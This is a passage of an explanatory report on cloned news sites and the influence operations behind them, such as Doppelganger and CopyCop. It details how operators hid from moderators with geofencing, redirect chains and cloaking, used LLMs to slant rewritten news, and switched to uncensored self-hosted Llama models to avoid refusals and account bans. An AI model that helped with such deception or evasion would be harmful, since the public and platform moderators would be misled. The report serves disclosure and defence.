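# Cloned News Websites and How AI Developers Detect and Disrupt the Operations Behind Them

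## What is a cloned news site, and who makes them?

A cloned news site copies the name and design of a real news outlet, usually at a similar web address, to publish false or slanted stories. Most of the documented ones belong to influence operations, which are coordinated attempts to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind them. Researchers tie the largest of these operations to Russia and others to Iran and China. Fraudsters also clone news sites to sell fake investments. Generative AI has given all of these groups a cheap way to write, translate and narrate stories, so AI developers now look for such operations among their users.

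One cloned page imitated the design of the French newspaper Le Monde and carried a forged article at lemonde[.]com[.]co. The newspaper's real address ends in .fr. Novaknown's *Russia Put 906 Fake Reports Under 163 Real News Brands* (2026) reports that Viginum, the French government agency that watches for foreign interference online, documented this page and a fake of the German tabloid Bild at bild-news[.]ltd. The operators also put the name of a real Le Monde journalist on one of the fakes, and the journalist responded, "I have absolutely nothing to do with this content."

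### Clones, invented outlets and faked clips

The Le Monde page is a cloned news site because it copies a real newspaper. An invented outlet, such as Clear Story News, is a website or social media page that poses as a news organisation but copies no existing one. In March 2025, according to The Star's *Hijacking news* (2025), Clear Story News carried a false story that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, was using US taxpayers' money to pay Western journalists to target Donald Trump. The story used an image of a letter, supposedly from Zelensky's office, as proof. NewsGuard, a US company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, judged the letter a fabrication with a digitally altered seal and signature.

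A faked clip is a video or image that carries a real outlet's logo, and sometimes a reporter's cloned voice, and spreads without a website. In January 2026 the broadcaster Euronews reported that forgers had cloned its journalists' voices for clips blaming a Ukrainian refugee for the fire at the Swiss resort of Crans-Montana. The clips showed a photograph of a 2019 explosion in Poland.

The options for dealing with a fake depend on its format. A cloned site or an invented outlet needs a domain name, a hosting company and a link that brings readers in, and a court or a company can cut off any of these. A faked clip, by contrast, needs only an account on X or Telegram.

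All the formats work because many readers trust a report when they recognize the outlet, and few can check the claims for themselves. In April 2026, Telegram channels close to the Kremlin shared an article with the logo and layout of the French magazine Le Point. It claimed that 20,000 Ukrainian soldiers, brought to France for treatment, had deserted and joined criminal gangs. France does treat wounded Ukrainians (6,400 according to NewsGuard, about 200 according to the broadcaster France 24), but Le Point never published the article. Wannenmacher (2026), in *Russische Medienfälschungen*, an article for the Austrian fact-checking site Mimikama, explains that nobody takes a lie seriously without a source, so forgers borrow one. They often attribute invented quotations to real experts for the same reason.

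It is harder to say how much the borrowed name adds. NewsGuard interprets the growing number of fakes as a sign that the Russian side thinks the method works, but Wannenmacher points out that this is a judgement, not proof. A fake can also have an effect without being believed, because a viewer who learns that a Euronews clip was forged may trust the next real one less.

### The operations

Four operations recur in the research. The Russian entries below mostly follow NewsGuard's August 2026 guide, *The Who and How of Ten Years of Russian Disinformation*.

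| Operation | Period | Suspected sponsor | Main format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endless Mayfly | Exposed in 2019 | Iran-linked | Cloned news sites |
| Doppelganger | Since May 2022 at the latest; much quieter since 2024 | The Kremlin, through two Moscow firms, the Social Design Agency and Structura | Cloned news sites |
| Storm-1516 (its sites: CopyCop) | Since 2023; active in 2026 | Kremlin-linked; John Mark Dougan, an American in Moscow, runs the sites | Invented outlets, some cloned sites, staged or faked video |
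| Matryoshka (also Operation Overload) | Since 2023 at the latest; active in 2026 | Kremlin-linked | Faked clips |

Cloning a newspaper has never required AI. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, exposed Endless Mayfly more than three years before ChatGPT came out.

EU DisinfoLab, a Brussels organisation that investigates disinformation, named the Doppelganger operation. *Doppelganger* (Alaphilippe, Machado et al., 2022) described an operation that had bought dozens of domain names resembling those of real media and copied at least 17 outlets, among them Bild, the Guardian and the Italian news agency Ansa. According to EU DisinfoLab's summary, the copied outlets were from Germany, Britain, France, Italy, Latvia and Ukraine. The next section covers how the operators got readers onto the cloned pages.

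The case for state direction is stronger for Doppelganger than for the other Russian operations. NewsGuard calls it "Kremlin-backed", a label it uses only for operations that it knows the Kremlin funds directly. The US, the EU and the UK have sanctioned Ilya Gambashidze, founder of the Social Design Agency. The US Department of Justice names Sergei Kiriyenko, a deputy head of Vladimir Putin's staff, as an overseer of foreign influence work. French intelligence also named Kiriyenko as the organiser of a larger operation that included RRN, an invented outlet, according to Fortune's *Russia intensifies disinformation campaigns against France* (2024). Russia denied running any such campaigns. Lyndell's investigation for the Russian exile outlet The Insider, *Putin's “Doppelgängers”* (2026), traced the staff of the European campaign to the Foreign Ministry, its university MGIMO and the Security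 Council.

Doppelganger has gone quiet, but its makers may not have stopped. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026), published by Bloomberg, is based on 73 leaked Social Design Agency files, the latest from April 2026. The files describe the agency's plans for a network of Wikipedia-style reference sites, media outlets and phony think tanks, which are closer to invented outlets than to clones.

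Researchers use the names Storm-1516 and CopyCop differently. Recorded Future (2025), a US threat intelligence company, treats them as two names for one network. NewsGuard uses CopyCop for the websites and their social media accounts, and Storm-1516 for the campaign whose claims they spread. NewsGuard's usage is more helpful because the campaign can also spread a fake through X accounts alone. Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who fled to Russia in 2016, runs about 300 of the sites, by NewsGuard's count. Viginum put the number above 290 in May 2025, and Recorded Future found at least 200 new ones in the six months from March 2025. These totals are hard to reconcile, most likely because sites come and go and each group defines the network differently.

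France has studied Storm-1516 most closely. Viginum tracked nearly 80 of its campaigns between August 2023 and early March 2025, according to The Express Tribune's *France says dozens of disinformation attacks came from Russia* (2025). The annexes to the official report from SGDSN, the French defence and security secretariat, list each campaign and CopyCop domain. French readers have been a growing target since. *Local French media outlets imitated as part of Russian propaganda strategy* (Nilsson-Julien, 2025), a Euronews article, describes invented local papers that mix real news, reworked with AI, with alarming headlines. Researchers think Dougan is probably behind these papers too. NewsGuard rated a network of 139 such French sites in October 2025.

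NewsGuard links the shift to changes in aid to Ukraine. US aid fell by 99 percent in 2025, while European military aid rose 67 percent above its average for 2022 to 2024, so an operation that wants to cut off Ukraine's support now has more to gain by targeting France and Germany than the US. France also elects a president in April 2027. Meduza's *How Russia is impersonating French news outlets* (August 2026) described at least three cases within two weeks in which Russian networks spread false stories about possible candidates, sometimes under the names of popular French outlets.

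Matryoshka, named after the Russian nesting doll, relies on posting many videos. Its operators make simple videos with real logos and invented quotations attributed to celebrities and experts, and post them on X and Telegram. NewsGuard estimated that they produced about seven videos a day in August 2026 and about a dozen a day a month later.

Investigators also attribute a network of fake media sites, Fawn Mianju, to China (Atlantico, *Propagande à l'IA*, 2026). Criminals clone news sites for money, with no political aim. Pal's *Scammers are now cloning trusted news websites to steal your money* (July 2026) reports that they copy trusted sites and fill them with AI-generated articles promoting fake investment schemes. An influence operation needs many readers to shift opinion even slightly, whereas a fraudster can make a living from a few who pay.

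### Where AI developers come in

Chine Labbé of NewsGuard told France 24 that AI lets anyone set up a fake news site for free. This kind of AI, called a generative model, is a program that has learned patterns from a very large body of text, pictures or sound and can produce new material of the same kind on request. It can draft a crime story in the style of a French regional paper in seconds.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers run their models on their own computers and serve customers over the internet. A user account is a customer's registration with the developer, typically with an email address, a phone number or payment details. Some customers type their requests into a website or an app. Others use an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send requests and receive answers automatically, by the thousand if needed. An operator can polish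 a single article in the app or use the API to fill 200 websites.

In both cases the requests pass through the developer's machines, so the developer has a chance to notice what a customer is doing and close the account. It can't do this with a self-hosted model, which users run on their own machines. Recorded Future found that CopyCop had begun to use openly available language models, a change that helps the network keep operating if a developer cuts it off.

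### How many fakes there are

The best public figure for the present scale comes from NewsGuard's *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands*, published on 28 September 2026, which found 906 fakes in the names of 163 news brands from 21 countries. Novaknown gives the period as March 2023 to September 2026, while Wannenmacher starts it with Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Euronews was imitated most often, with 82 fakes, about one in eleven. Libération followed with 39, the French broadcaster BFM with 35, France 24 with 34 and the BBC with 30. The forgers also imitated less famous titles, such as the Yorkshire Post and the French regional paper La Montagne.

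NewsGuard first presented these findings under a headline about an 850 percent surge. Its analysts had counted 44 fakes from January to June 2025 and 421 in the same months of 2026. The company later dropped the headline, explaining in an editor's note that the figure "may have overstated the uptick in activity" because the searches in 2025 "were not as rigorous as they have been in 2026". The number of fakes may well have risen steeply, but these counts alone cannot show by how much, because some of the increase may come from more thorough searching.

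The total of 906 does not depend on the comparison, but it is a minimum. NewsGuard's own lower estimate is that Matryoshka produces seven fakes a day. At that rate, Matryoshka alone would have produced over 1,200 in the first half of 2026, three times what the analysts counted for all the operations together.

NewsGuard's count of 906 covers reports and videos that forgers falsely credited to real outlets, whatever form they took. It isn't a count of cloned websites, so it isn't evidence of a boom in them. It excludes invented outlets such as Clear Story News, and therefore most of the CopyCop network. The bulk are faked clips, since NewsGuard attributes most of the 906 to Matryoshka and Storm-1516, and Doppelganger has published little since 2024.

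NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells its ratings to advertisers who want to avoid unreliable sites, and it has licensed the same data to AI companies since February 2023 (Sibarium, 2026, *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Program AI Models*). That article, in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, is hostile, and its main complaint is that NewsGuard scores Chinese state media above many American outlets. The complaint has no bearing on whether a given Euronews clip is a forgery. But the commercial interest is a fair reason to be cautious about NewsGuard's trend figures, because the company benefits when false news seems to be growing.

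NewsGuard is a victim too, and counted 25 fakes in its own name. *Russia's Latest Target*, by Maitland and Sadeghi of NewsGuard's staff, lists some of the stories, which claimed that NewsGuard was firing its employees, had taken secret bribes from Moldovan officials, and had uncovered election fraud in Moldova. Others found many of the same forgeries, which supports the count. Viginum, Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation, Euronews and the volunteer group Antibot4Navalny had flagged most of the individual cases that Novaknown describes.

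### The Breakout Scale

A tally of fakes measures output, and an operation can publish a great deal that nobody outside its own accounts ever sees. Investigators therefore often grade operations on the Breakout Scale, which the researcher Ben Nimmo proposed in 2020. Nimmo later joined OpenAI, whose threat reports (documents in which a company describes misuse of its service and its response) use the scale. It has six steps:

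1. The operation stays on one platform and inside one community, often its own fake accounts.
2. It either runs on several platforms without leaving its first communities, or escapes to new communities on a single platform.
3. It runs on several platforms and reaches new communities on more than one of them.
4. Mainstream media outside social networks pick up its material and repeat it.
5. Celebrities, politicians or other people with large followings amplify it.
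6. It sets off a policy response or some other concrete action, or it carries a call for violence.

The steps measure where a story has spread, not how many people have seen it. A faked clip with a million views from automated accounts can still be on the first step, while a forgery that few people have seen would reach the fifth if a presidential candidate repeated it on television.

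## How did Doppelganger put a copied page in front of readers?

Doppelganger's operators copied the design of a real news site, published an invented article on the copy, and used fake accounts and paid advertisements to bring readers to it. The fullest evidence of how they worked is in the US Department of Justice's 277-page *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2024), in which an FBI agent presents records from domain sellers, payment companies and the Social Design Agency (SDA) itself.

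These records make it possible to follow one article through most of the process. The article, headlined "Middle East Coalition of US Allies Crumbles like a House of Cards", appeared on washingtonpost[.]pm, a copy of the Washington Post's website. Osadchuk and Carvin's *How Russia mimicked real news sites* (2024) lists it among the fakes published under the name of Loveday Morris, a real Post reporter. The study was written for the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank.

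### Choosing the outlets

SDA's founder, Ilya Gambashidze, took notes at meetings in Russia's Presidential Administration. On 13 July 2022 he wrote that the group had earlier persuaded an official, whom the FBI believes was Sergei Kiriyenko, to target five countries, but that the official now refused. They settled on Germany because "the Germans are more dependent than the French".

The domain registrations changed within days. Qurium, a Swedish foundation that does digital forensics for independent media, worked with EU DisinfoLab on the first exposure of Doppelganger. Qurium's *Under the hood of a Doppelgänger* gives registration dates for about 50 fake domains from the summer of 2022. Nine of the 14 registered by 14 July copied outlets outside Germany, such as the Guardian and the Italian agency Ansa. From 18 July onwards, all but one imitated a German outlet. The list is incomplete, since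 the FBI later found copies of Italy's La Repubblica from roughly the same months, but the timing suggests that the meetings steered the work.

In autumn 2023 SDA turned to the United States and began planning "The Good Old U.S.A. Project", which aimed to persuade Americans, ahead of the 2024 elections, that their government should fix problems at home instead of spending money on Ukraine. By then the operators already had a fake Fox News website and had copied the sites of institutions as well as newspapers. US Cyber Command's *Russian Disinformation Campaign “DoppelGänger” Unmasked* (2024) gives the example of nato[.]ws, where a false press release announced that NATO members had agreed to double the alliance's military budget.

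### Registering the address

The address washingtonpost[.]pm differs from the newspaper's real address only in its ending, which should be .com. Alaphilippe and colleagues counted 1,589 such endings available in 2022, far more than most newspapers would buy. When the operators wanted a familiar ending or had used up the good ones, they misspelled the name, as in blld[.]live for Bild and t-onlinl[.]life for the German portal T-Online.

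Doppelganger's operators bought many of the domains through four invented customers, whom the US Department of Justice calls Kamcopec, Kethorn, Kaspartill and Anguillet. Kamcopec leased 30 copycat domains, including washingtonpost[.]ltd, from the American seller GoDaddy under the name Iakov Shultz and with a Polish address. It gave a different name to another seller, Namecheap. Some payments were in cryptocurrency, and others were made with credit cards that US banks had issued to an American company with staff in Russia. The operators logged in through rented servers, in one case through at least three in a row.

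All this hid their names but left patterns. Most logins fell within Moscow business hours. All four customers had leased copies of Der Spiegel, and three had leased copies of Bild. The cryptocurrency came from a cluster of wallets that a single exchange account had funded. The account's owner, a Russian whom the FBI calls Konstantin, said he moved money for people he had no direct contact with, so the payments have been traced only as far as a middleman.

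Qurium found a quicker way to trace the sites, using their security certificates. The operators had put their first sites behind Cloudflare, a service that stands between a website and its visitors and hides the site's server. But each site still needed a certificate, a file that lets a browser encrypt the connection and names the domain it belongs to. Qurium wrote scripts to look for copycat domain names with unusual endings, collected their certificates, and searched the internet for servers presenting the same ones. Starting from five domains, it found more than 50 on a handful of servers, which suggested a single operator.

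### Copying the page

A doubtful reader who clicked the logo, the menu or the byline on washingtonpost[.]pm landed on the real Washington Post site. Viginum, the French agency, found that the clones reused the source code of the sites they copied. The US Treasury noted that they also reproduced the cookie notice.

Because the fake pages copied the originals so closely, they loaded images and other files directly from the real newspapers' servers, which produced error messages that Qurium noticed. The fake Washington Post also filled its margins with real Post stories. Osadchuk and Carvin point out that, as a result, an article accusing Democrats of planning election fraud linked to the Post's own reporting on Russian influence operations. The copied pages also carried registered trademarks, which gave US prosecutors a second legal ground for seizing domains.

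### Writing the story

The House of Cards article probably began in Russian. The US Department of Justice obtained at least 27 invoices for translation work from SDA's files. One, dated 18 December 2023, lists six file names that match articles on washingtonpost[.]pm or fox-news[.]in, including "Middle East Coalition of US Allies Crumbles". This invoice is among the strongest evidence in the case because it connects SDA to a particular fake article.

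Research on two sister sites also points to Russian originals. Reliable Recent News (RRN) and War on Fakes, a site posing as a fact-checker, published in up to seven languages. Heppell, Bontcheva and Scarton (2023), in *Analysing State-Backed Propaganda Websites*, collected 14,053 translations of 3,447 articles from the two sites and found Cyrillic characters in 178 of them. About 40 contained a leftover Russian sentence. Two Arabic articles contained the Russian words for "save translation", probably copied by accident from the buttons of a translation program. Fewer than one post in ten appeared at a weekend, and output was lowest during the Russian New Year holidays.

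The operators could have used both machine translation and paid translators. The evidence of machine translation dates from 2022 and early 2023. The invoice for paid translation dates from the end of 2023, when the operators were writing for Americans and may have wanted better English. The translation suppliers may also have used software. Some of the operators had ChatGPT accounts, which a later section covers.

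The operators could publish the same text under several brands. Meta found an article about the massacre at Bucha, in Ukraine, on a fake Guardian in English, a fake Ansa in Italian and a fake Spiegel in German, all on the same day. The operators also used one fake as a source for another. In July 2022 they ran a poll on a clone of the Ukrainian news agency RBC-Ukraine, asking readers whether they would rather live in Poland, Ukraine or Russia. Days later a fake Bild carried a video claiming that 68 percent of Ukrainians had chosen Russia. Alaphilippe and colleagues looked at the code of two other polls, on another Bild clone, and found that the results, which added up to 95 percent, had been written in before anyone voted.

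Qurium downloaded 15 videos from different clones and found that their file names all followed one pattern. Data inside the files listed the videos' components, some with Russian names. It also listed the time zones of the editing computers, including GMT+8, which covers Irkutsk in Siberia.

### Redirect chains and geofencing

Anyone who typed washingtonpost[.]pm got a blank page or an error. The House of Cards article appeared only at its own full address, and search engines generally did not list the site. A moderator or a newspaper's lawyer who checked only the domain would not find the article. Readers would not come across it by chance either, so the operators had to bring them in through links.

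Those links often led to an intermediate site first. In 2022, Qurium recorded a link to a fake Tagesspiegel article about a visit to Germany by Lloyd Austin, then the US defence secretary. When Qurium opened it from a German internet address, the server redirected the visitor to nd-aktuell[.]net, a copy of the newspaper Neues Deutschland, which displayed the article. When Qurium used an address outside Germany, the server returned "Old Sultan", a fairy tale by the Brothers Grimm. This technique, called geofencing, shows a page only to visitors whose internet address is in a chosen country. It hid the fakes from many of the people most likely to report them, including platform staff and researchers abroad.

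Doppelganger directed readers with Keitaro, Estonian software that advertisers use to route and count visitors. Qurium identified it from the cookies that the site placed in visitors' browsers and from a file called kclient.php, which the operators had left in an open folder on one of their servers. The decoded cookies showed that each article had its own campaign number, so the operators could count the clicks on every story. Qurium guessed that they had to report results to a client. Internal papers that the Washington Post obtained in 2024 supported the guess because they showed weekly performance reports, according to EU DisinfoLab's *Doppelganger Hub* (2022), an archive that the organisation has kept updating. Keitaro told EU DisinfoLab that its licence prohibits such use.

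By the time of the House of Cards article, readers passed through more steps to reach a cloned page. Qurium (2024) examined how the operators had spread thousands of articles on X since October 2023. They posted links to hundreds of disposable domains, each of which redirected the reader through several more before the fake article opened. These redirects protect the clone, because a platform that blocks the link in a post blocks only a disposable address. Criminals distribute malware and phishing pages in the same way. An American who found the House of Cards article on X probably reached it through such redirects.

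By August 2024, Meta had published more than 6,000 indicators of Doppelganger, details such as domain names that help other companies recognise an operation. Throwaway redirect domains made up 96 percent of them. On Facebook, the operators also rented a cloaking service, which shows moderators a harmless page and everyone else the intended page. Qurium's *When Kehr meets VexTrio* traced the service to a provider called Kehr, which Bitcoin scammers also used.

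The operators used the same suppliers as criminals, which gave them experienced help but also put many of their domains in one place. *Inside Doppelganger* (2024), by the German investigative newsroom CORRECTIV, reports that hundreds of the campaign's domains led to one hosting company, TNSecurity, which had named part of its network "Evil Empire". Bavaria's domestic intelligence service obtained data from two of the operation's servers. They held records of 7,983 campaigns from May 2023 to July 2024, of which 2,250 targeted Germany, 2,245 France, 1,339 Ukraine and 1,024 the United States.

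### Advertisements and throwaway accounts

SDA prepared promotional material along with its articles. Its manual for a campaign aimed at Ukrainians specifies articles of 2,000 to 5,000 characters, each with ten ready-made comments and three teasers for social networks. For an English article about America's decline, SDA drafted comments to be posted by an invented American "living in a small town". The House of Cards article probably came with similar material.

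On Facebook, the operators relied on pages that they created in bulk, used for a single advertisement and then dropped. In one early network, profiles that were all named Odette and claimed to work for Netflix pasted links under posts on well-known pages, where users would see them without following anyone new. Meta estimated that the operation had spent about $105,000 on advertisements by September 2022. Viginum counted more than 160 pages and 600 sponsored posts between February and July 2023. For the American campaign, the operators ran pages with names like "CNN California" and "California BBC" and paid with US credit cards.

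SDA's planners expected to lose these accounts and called them "perishable". Creating them in batches kept the campaign running when Facebook deleted some, but it also exposed the networks. Alaphilippe and colleagues found sets of pages that shared a name or profile picture, and Meta's public ad archive let outsiders see what the pages had paid to promote.

Doppelganger posted more on X than on any other platform. Analysts at the German Foreign Office identified more than 50,000 fake accounts there, which posted over a million German-language messages between 20 December 2023 and 20 January 2024.

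### Who ran it, and how investigators know

EU DisinfoLab named no culprit when it published its findings in September 2022. The operators had used a Russian domain seller and Russian-language computers, but the researchers could not rule out that someone was trying to frame Russia. Meta, which has account records that outsiders cannot see, named SDA and Structura that December. Viginum agreed in June 2023.

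Viginum also found the link to ANO Dialog, an organisation supervised by the Presidential Administration and Moscow's city government. Timofey Vasiliev, who had worked for ANO Dialog, updated the registration of War on Fakes in 2023. The site's administrator login led to RRN's original address, and RRN's first articles were copied from War on Fakes.

According to the US Department of Justice, SDA and Structura made the clones, ANO Dialog ran the invented outlets, and Kiriyenko supervised both. Gambashidze's notes cover at least 20 meetings at the Presidential Administration between April 2022 and April 2023. In August 2022 he wrote that articles would go to Kiriyenko's office and that "so far three were well received". In January 2023 he wrote, "They are expecting fake news from us every day."

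The evidence is uneven. The translation invoices tie SDA directly to particular fake pages, and an SDA employee's email account shared a device with the address of Journalisten Freikorps, an invented German outlet. The evidence for Kiriyenko's role depends partly on the FBI's reading of the initials "SVK" in the notes, although these fit his full name and the rest of the notes describe someone with authority over the project. No public record connects the four invented domain buyers to named employees. The agent had to show only probable cause, a much lower standard than a criminal trial requires. Gambashidze's reply, which reached the FBI through a relative in the United States, was that "what they say about me is not completely true."

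### Goals, staff and quotas

Besides praising Russia, the agency planned to "escalate internal tensions" in countries allied with the United States through a project for Germany and France called "International Conflict Incitement". A proposal for the US called for "a minimum of fake news and a maximum of realistic information", and for writers to keep repeating that the official media were hiding the truth. The House of Cards headline fits this approach because it is a harsh opinion about real events.

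A proposal for a campaign in Israel gives the clearest picture of the staffing. It lists ten units, including two that monitor media and social networks, an analysis group, a creative group whose tasks include "fake news", a production group, translators, a distribution group and a reporting group. Together they were to produce:

- four articles a day for the project's own portal or for "mirrors", SDA's word for clones
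- 20 social media posts a day
- 300 comments a day
- three memes or cartoons a day
- three video clips a week

The quota for France and Germany was 1,000 comments a day each. These figures come from proposals and plans, and an agency that depends on state contracts has reason to promise a lot. They show what SDA offered the Kremlin but are weaker evidence of what it delivered.

The same commercial motive led SDA to treat critical reports about the campaign as proof of success for its client. One internal document summarises 15 publications by Meta, Le Monde, the Washington Post and others, and concludes that Western countries are "seriously concerned by the effectiveness of the project". EU DisinfoLab cites the historian Thomas Rid on this problem and advises caution about claims of impact.

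### A history of exposure

EU DisinfoLab's archive and the investigators' own reports give this sequence:

- **August 2022:** The German outlets T-Online and Süddeutsche Zeitung report on cloned German sites.
- **September 2022:** EU DisinfoLab, Qurium, Meta and DFRLab publish their investigations.
- **December 2022:** Meta names SDA and Structura.
- **June and July 2023:** Viginum publishes its findings on RRN, and the EU sanctions the companies.
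- **December 2023:** Recorded Future describes the redirect system and six invented outlets.
- **March 2024:** The US sanctions Gambashidze, SDA and Structura.
- **July 2024:** Qurium and CORRECTIV identify the hosting companies.
- **September 2024:** The Justice Department publishes the affidavit, and a group of European newsrooms reports on leaked SDA files.
- **November 2024:** Qurium and CORRECTIV expose the Kehr cloaking service.

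For the first two years, the operators replaced the domains they lost. In July 2023, a week after Viginum's report identified rrn[.]world, one of them leased rrn[.]media. In February 2024, *Doppelgänger NG*, a report by the Israeli security company ClearSky, described a new network of more than 150 domains and attributed the rebuilding to Recorded Future's report two months earlier. Replacing a domain was cheap. One operator paid Namecheap $53.12 for three domains and a month of website software. The software cost $38.64, so each domain cost about five dollars.

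Exposing the suppliers in 2024 seems to have done more damage than publishing lists of domains. After its July report, Qurium saw the redirect servers move between networks as hosting companies distanced themselves from the operation. EDMO, a European network of fact-checkers and researchers, reported that by early November most links in the campaign's posts on X led to error pages, and it credits the work of Qurium and CORRECTIV. But the US had also seized 32 of the domains that September, so the two effects are hard to separate.

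### From clones towards invented outlets

The operators' plan included invented outlets early on. RRN dates from March 2022, and in January 2023 the planners discussed a "media cluster" of 40 to 50 websites per country. The following month an operator leased web addresses for several English-language brands, including My Pride, a site for gay and transgender readers. By early 2024 the operation had shifted toward these outlets. Wired reported that a campaign about the Texas border linked to the operators' own Warfare Insider, while earlier waves had linked to clones. Google's security firm Mandiant still saw clones in April 2024.

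None of the published SDA documents gives a reason for the shift from clones to invented outlets, but legal risk fits the evidence better than spam filters do. Le Monde, Süddeutsche Zeitung and the French paper 20 Minutes announced complaints over the clones, and rulings under international domain rules have returned copycat addresses to their rightful owners. No other publisher owns an invented name such as Warfare Insider. The agency did complain that social networks treat mass links to its "mirrors" as spam and delete them, but that complaint covered RRN and the other invented outlets too, so spam filtering can't explain a preference for them.

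Invented outlets could also target narrower audiences because they didn't have to imitate a real newspaper such as the Washington Post. Cropmarket Chronicles covered gun control and migration for Texas farmers. Osadchuk and Carvin found that this site had copied a China Daily article dismissing American worries about Chinese-owned farmland. Holy Land Herald targeted Jewish Americans. My Pride looked sympathetic to its readers but ran headlines such as "The Infiltration of LGBTQIA+ Propaganda in Popular TV shows".

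The change did not make the operators harder to trace. The FBI found a Google account, registered with a Russian phone number, that shared a device with 37 other email accounts, most of them named after invented outlets. Five supposedly separate customers had managed their domains from a single rented server in Estonia.

### Activity in 2025 and 2026

NewsGuard's August 2026 guide describes a sharp slowdown after 2024, which is consistent with the dead links that EDMO saw. In *Doppelgänger / RRN Disinformation Infrastructure Ecosystem 2026* (2026), DomainTools, a US company that tracks domain registrations, instead describes a professionally run network that has operated continuously since 2022 and still imitates media brands on a large scale.

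Both could be right, because they measure different things. DomainTools studies domains and servers, which can stay online while hardly anyone posts links to them. NewsGuard tracks the false stories. A clone that search engines ignore gets few readers unless someone keeps posting links to it, so NewsGuard's measure is the better guide to whether people still come across these pages. SDA has stayed in business, but the plans in the leaked files that Bloomberg reported on do not depend on copied newspapers.

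## Is generative AI used in these operations, and for what?

Russian influence operations use generative AI, mainly to rewrite thousands of other people's news articles and to fake voices and faces in videos. The evidence is good for CopyCop and many recent faked clips, but much weaker for Doppelganger, the operation best known for cloned news sites.

Doppelganger's first clones appeared months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the operators made them by reusing the newspapers' own source code. OpenAI was already selling access to GPT-3, an earlier large language model (LLM), a type of generative AI that writes text. Someone at the Social Design Agency could therefore have tried an LLM, but the cloning didn't require one.

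### How researchers can tell

The best evidence that these operations use generative AI is the remarks that language models often address to the user, which careless operators publish along with the article. In March 2024 the Miami Chronicle, one of CopyCop's invented outlets, published a summary of a story from the Russian newspaper Gazeta with a note that the summary was "in a conservative tone, as requested by the user". Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024) gives several such examples. These remarks are hard to explain in any other way, but they appear only when somebody is careless, so counting them gives a minimum estimate of AI use. They also don't reliably show which model wrote the text, because models' output about their own name or training is often wrong.

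Internal documents can identify the tools and the people who paid for them. But whoever leaks the documents chooses what to release, and a contractor's plan may describe work that nobody did.

AI-text detectors estimate whether a machine wrote a passage, usually from how predictable its wording is. They sometimes miss machine-written text and sometimes flag human writing. They tend to flag stiff English by non-native speakers, which is a serious weakness when the suspected writers are Russians.

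Investigators' judgement is the weakest evidence of AI use when nothing else supports it. An analyst may notice stock phrases or a flat voice, but these signs reveal only poor fakes. An analyst who already knows that a site is Russian may also be quicker to conclude that it uses AI.

### Are Doppelganger's clones AI-generated?

Commentators often describe Doppelganger's cloned sites as AI-generated. One source for this is Recorded Future's *Obfuscation and AI Content in the Russian Influence Network “Doppelgänger”* (2023). Recorded Future's web summary of the report presents "the use of generative AI for content creation" as a change in Doppelganger's tactics, without limiting the claim to any particular site, but the full report supports much less than that.

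The researchers described three campaigns. In one, more than 800 social media accounts promoted clones of the Ukrainian news outlets UNIAN, Obozrevatel and RBC-Ukraine, and the researchers did not attribute the clones' articles to AI. The other two campaigns used six invented outlets for American and German readers. The AI finding concerns only one of those outlets, Election Watch.

ZeroGPT, an AI-text detector, flagged many of Election Watch's articles as partly or almost wholly machine-written, and scored one about aid delays in the Middle East at 66 percent. The analysts also read the articles and noticed vague headlines, frequent use of "moreover" and "furthermore", and final paragraphs that began "In conclusion". The site lacked the strong bias of the other outlets, which they thought might be a result of AI authorship. They acknowledged that detectors are unreliable, and called both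 the use of AI and the site's link to Doppelganger "likely". The finding holds only if both judgments are right, and Election Watch is not a clone. The trade news site CyberScoop wrote of Doppelganger's "experimentation" with AI, which is a fairer description.

There is better evidence of AI use on one actual clone, though only for an image. Osadchuk and Carvin found that an article on the fake Washington Post, "Sleepy Joe Doesn't Go", carried an AI-generated image of Joe Biden losing a race to Donald Trump. The agency's own writers and paid translators may well have produced the article's text. Some of the operators also had ChatGPT accounts, so OpenAI could see requests that left no trace on the published pages.

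### CopyCop's rewritten news

The evidence for CopyCop is much stronger because its operators repeatedly left their instructions in published articles. On one site, Great British Geopolitics, Recorded Future found more than 90 articles containing the same instruction to rewrite the article "taking a conservative stance" against the French government's liberal policies. All of them reworked stories from the French outlets La Croix and TV5Monde. Another leftover text listed who should look good (Republicans, Trump and Russia, among others) and who should look bad (Democrats, Biden and big corporations).

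These mistakes show that the operators take an article and its picture from a real outlet, give the text to a model with an instruction written for that source, and post the result. The model translates and slants the text in one step. Recorded Future traced some of the pictures to Gazeta because the file names contained Gazeta's headlines in Cyrillic. Much of the work was probably automated, since the sites appeared to post every 60 minutes. The 12 sites that Recorded Future studied, not counting the older DCWeekly, had published over 19,000 articles by March 2024.

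Most of this text is filler. People write the network's own false stories by hand, and there are far fewer of them. One, in the London Crier, claimed that Zelensky had bought Highgrove House from King Charles for £20 million. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) reports that of 35 new sites aimed at Americans, only six had published the network's own stories or come up on social media. The other 29 had only reposted rewritten news. This filler makes a site look established before the operators need it to publish a false story.

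The operators sometimes use AI on the planted stories too. In June 2025, Silver City News ran an "exclusive" about Russian plans for huge strikes on Ukrainian cities. The article ended with a model's remark about providing "a clear and concise summary of the original text".

In its report on Storm-1516, which SGDSN published in May 2025, Viginum found that CopyCop's sites mainly carry press articles reworded by generative AI. Viginum analysed 77 of the campaign's operations. In at least 18, the false story first appeared on CopyCop's sites or social media accounts, and in 45 it first appeared on throwaway social media accounts. CopyCop's sites then repeated almost every story, sometimes on more than 100 domains at once. Their main role in the campaign is therefore to make claims from elsewhere look widely reported.

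### Self-hosted models

In September 2023 DCWeekly, an invented American news outlet run by John Mark Dougan, published an article with a notice that it "has been generated using OpenAI's GPT-3 language model". By September 2025 Recorded Future thought it very likely that the network had moved to self-hosted models, which it identified as uncensored versions of Llama 3. Meta lets anyone download Llama 3, and the uncensored versions have been altered so that they stop refusing requests.

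The researchers relied on several clues:

- At a Moscow round table in January 2025, Dougan complained that Western models were biased, mentioned an uncensored Llama model, and said that he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to train models on.
- In March 2025 a website with ties to Dougan had a login page for Open WebUI, a program for chatting with models on one's own machines.
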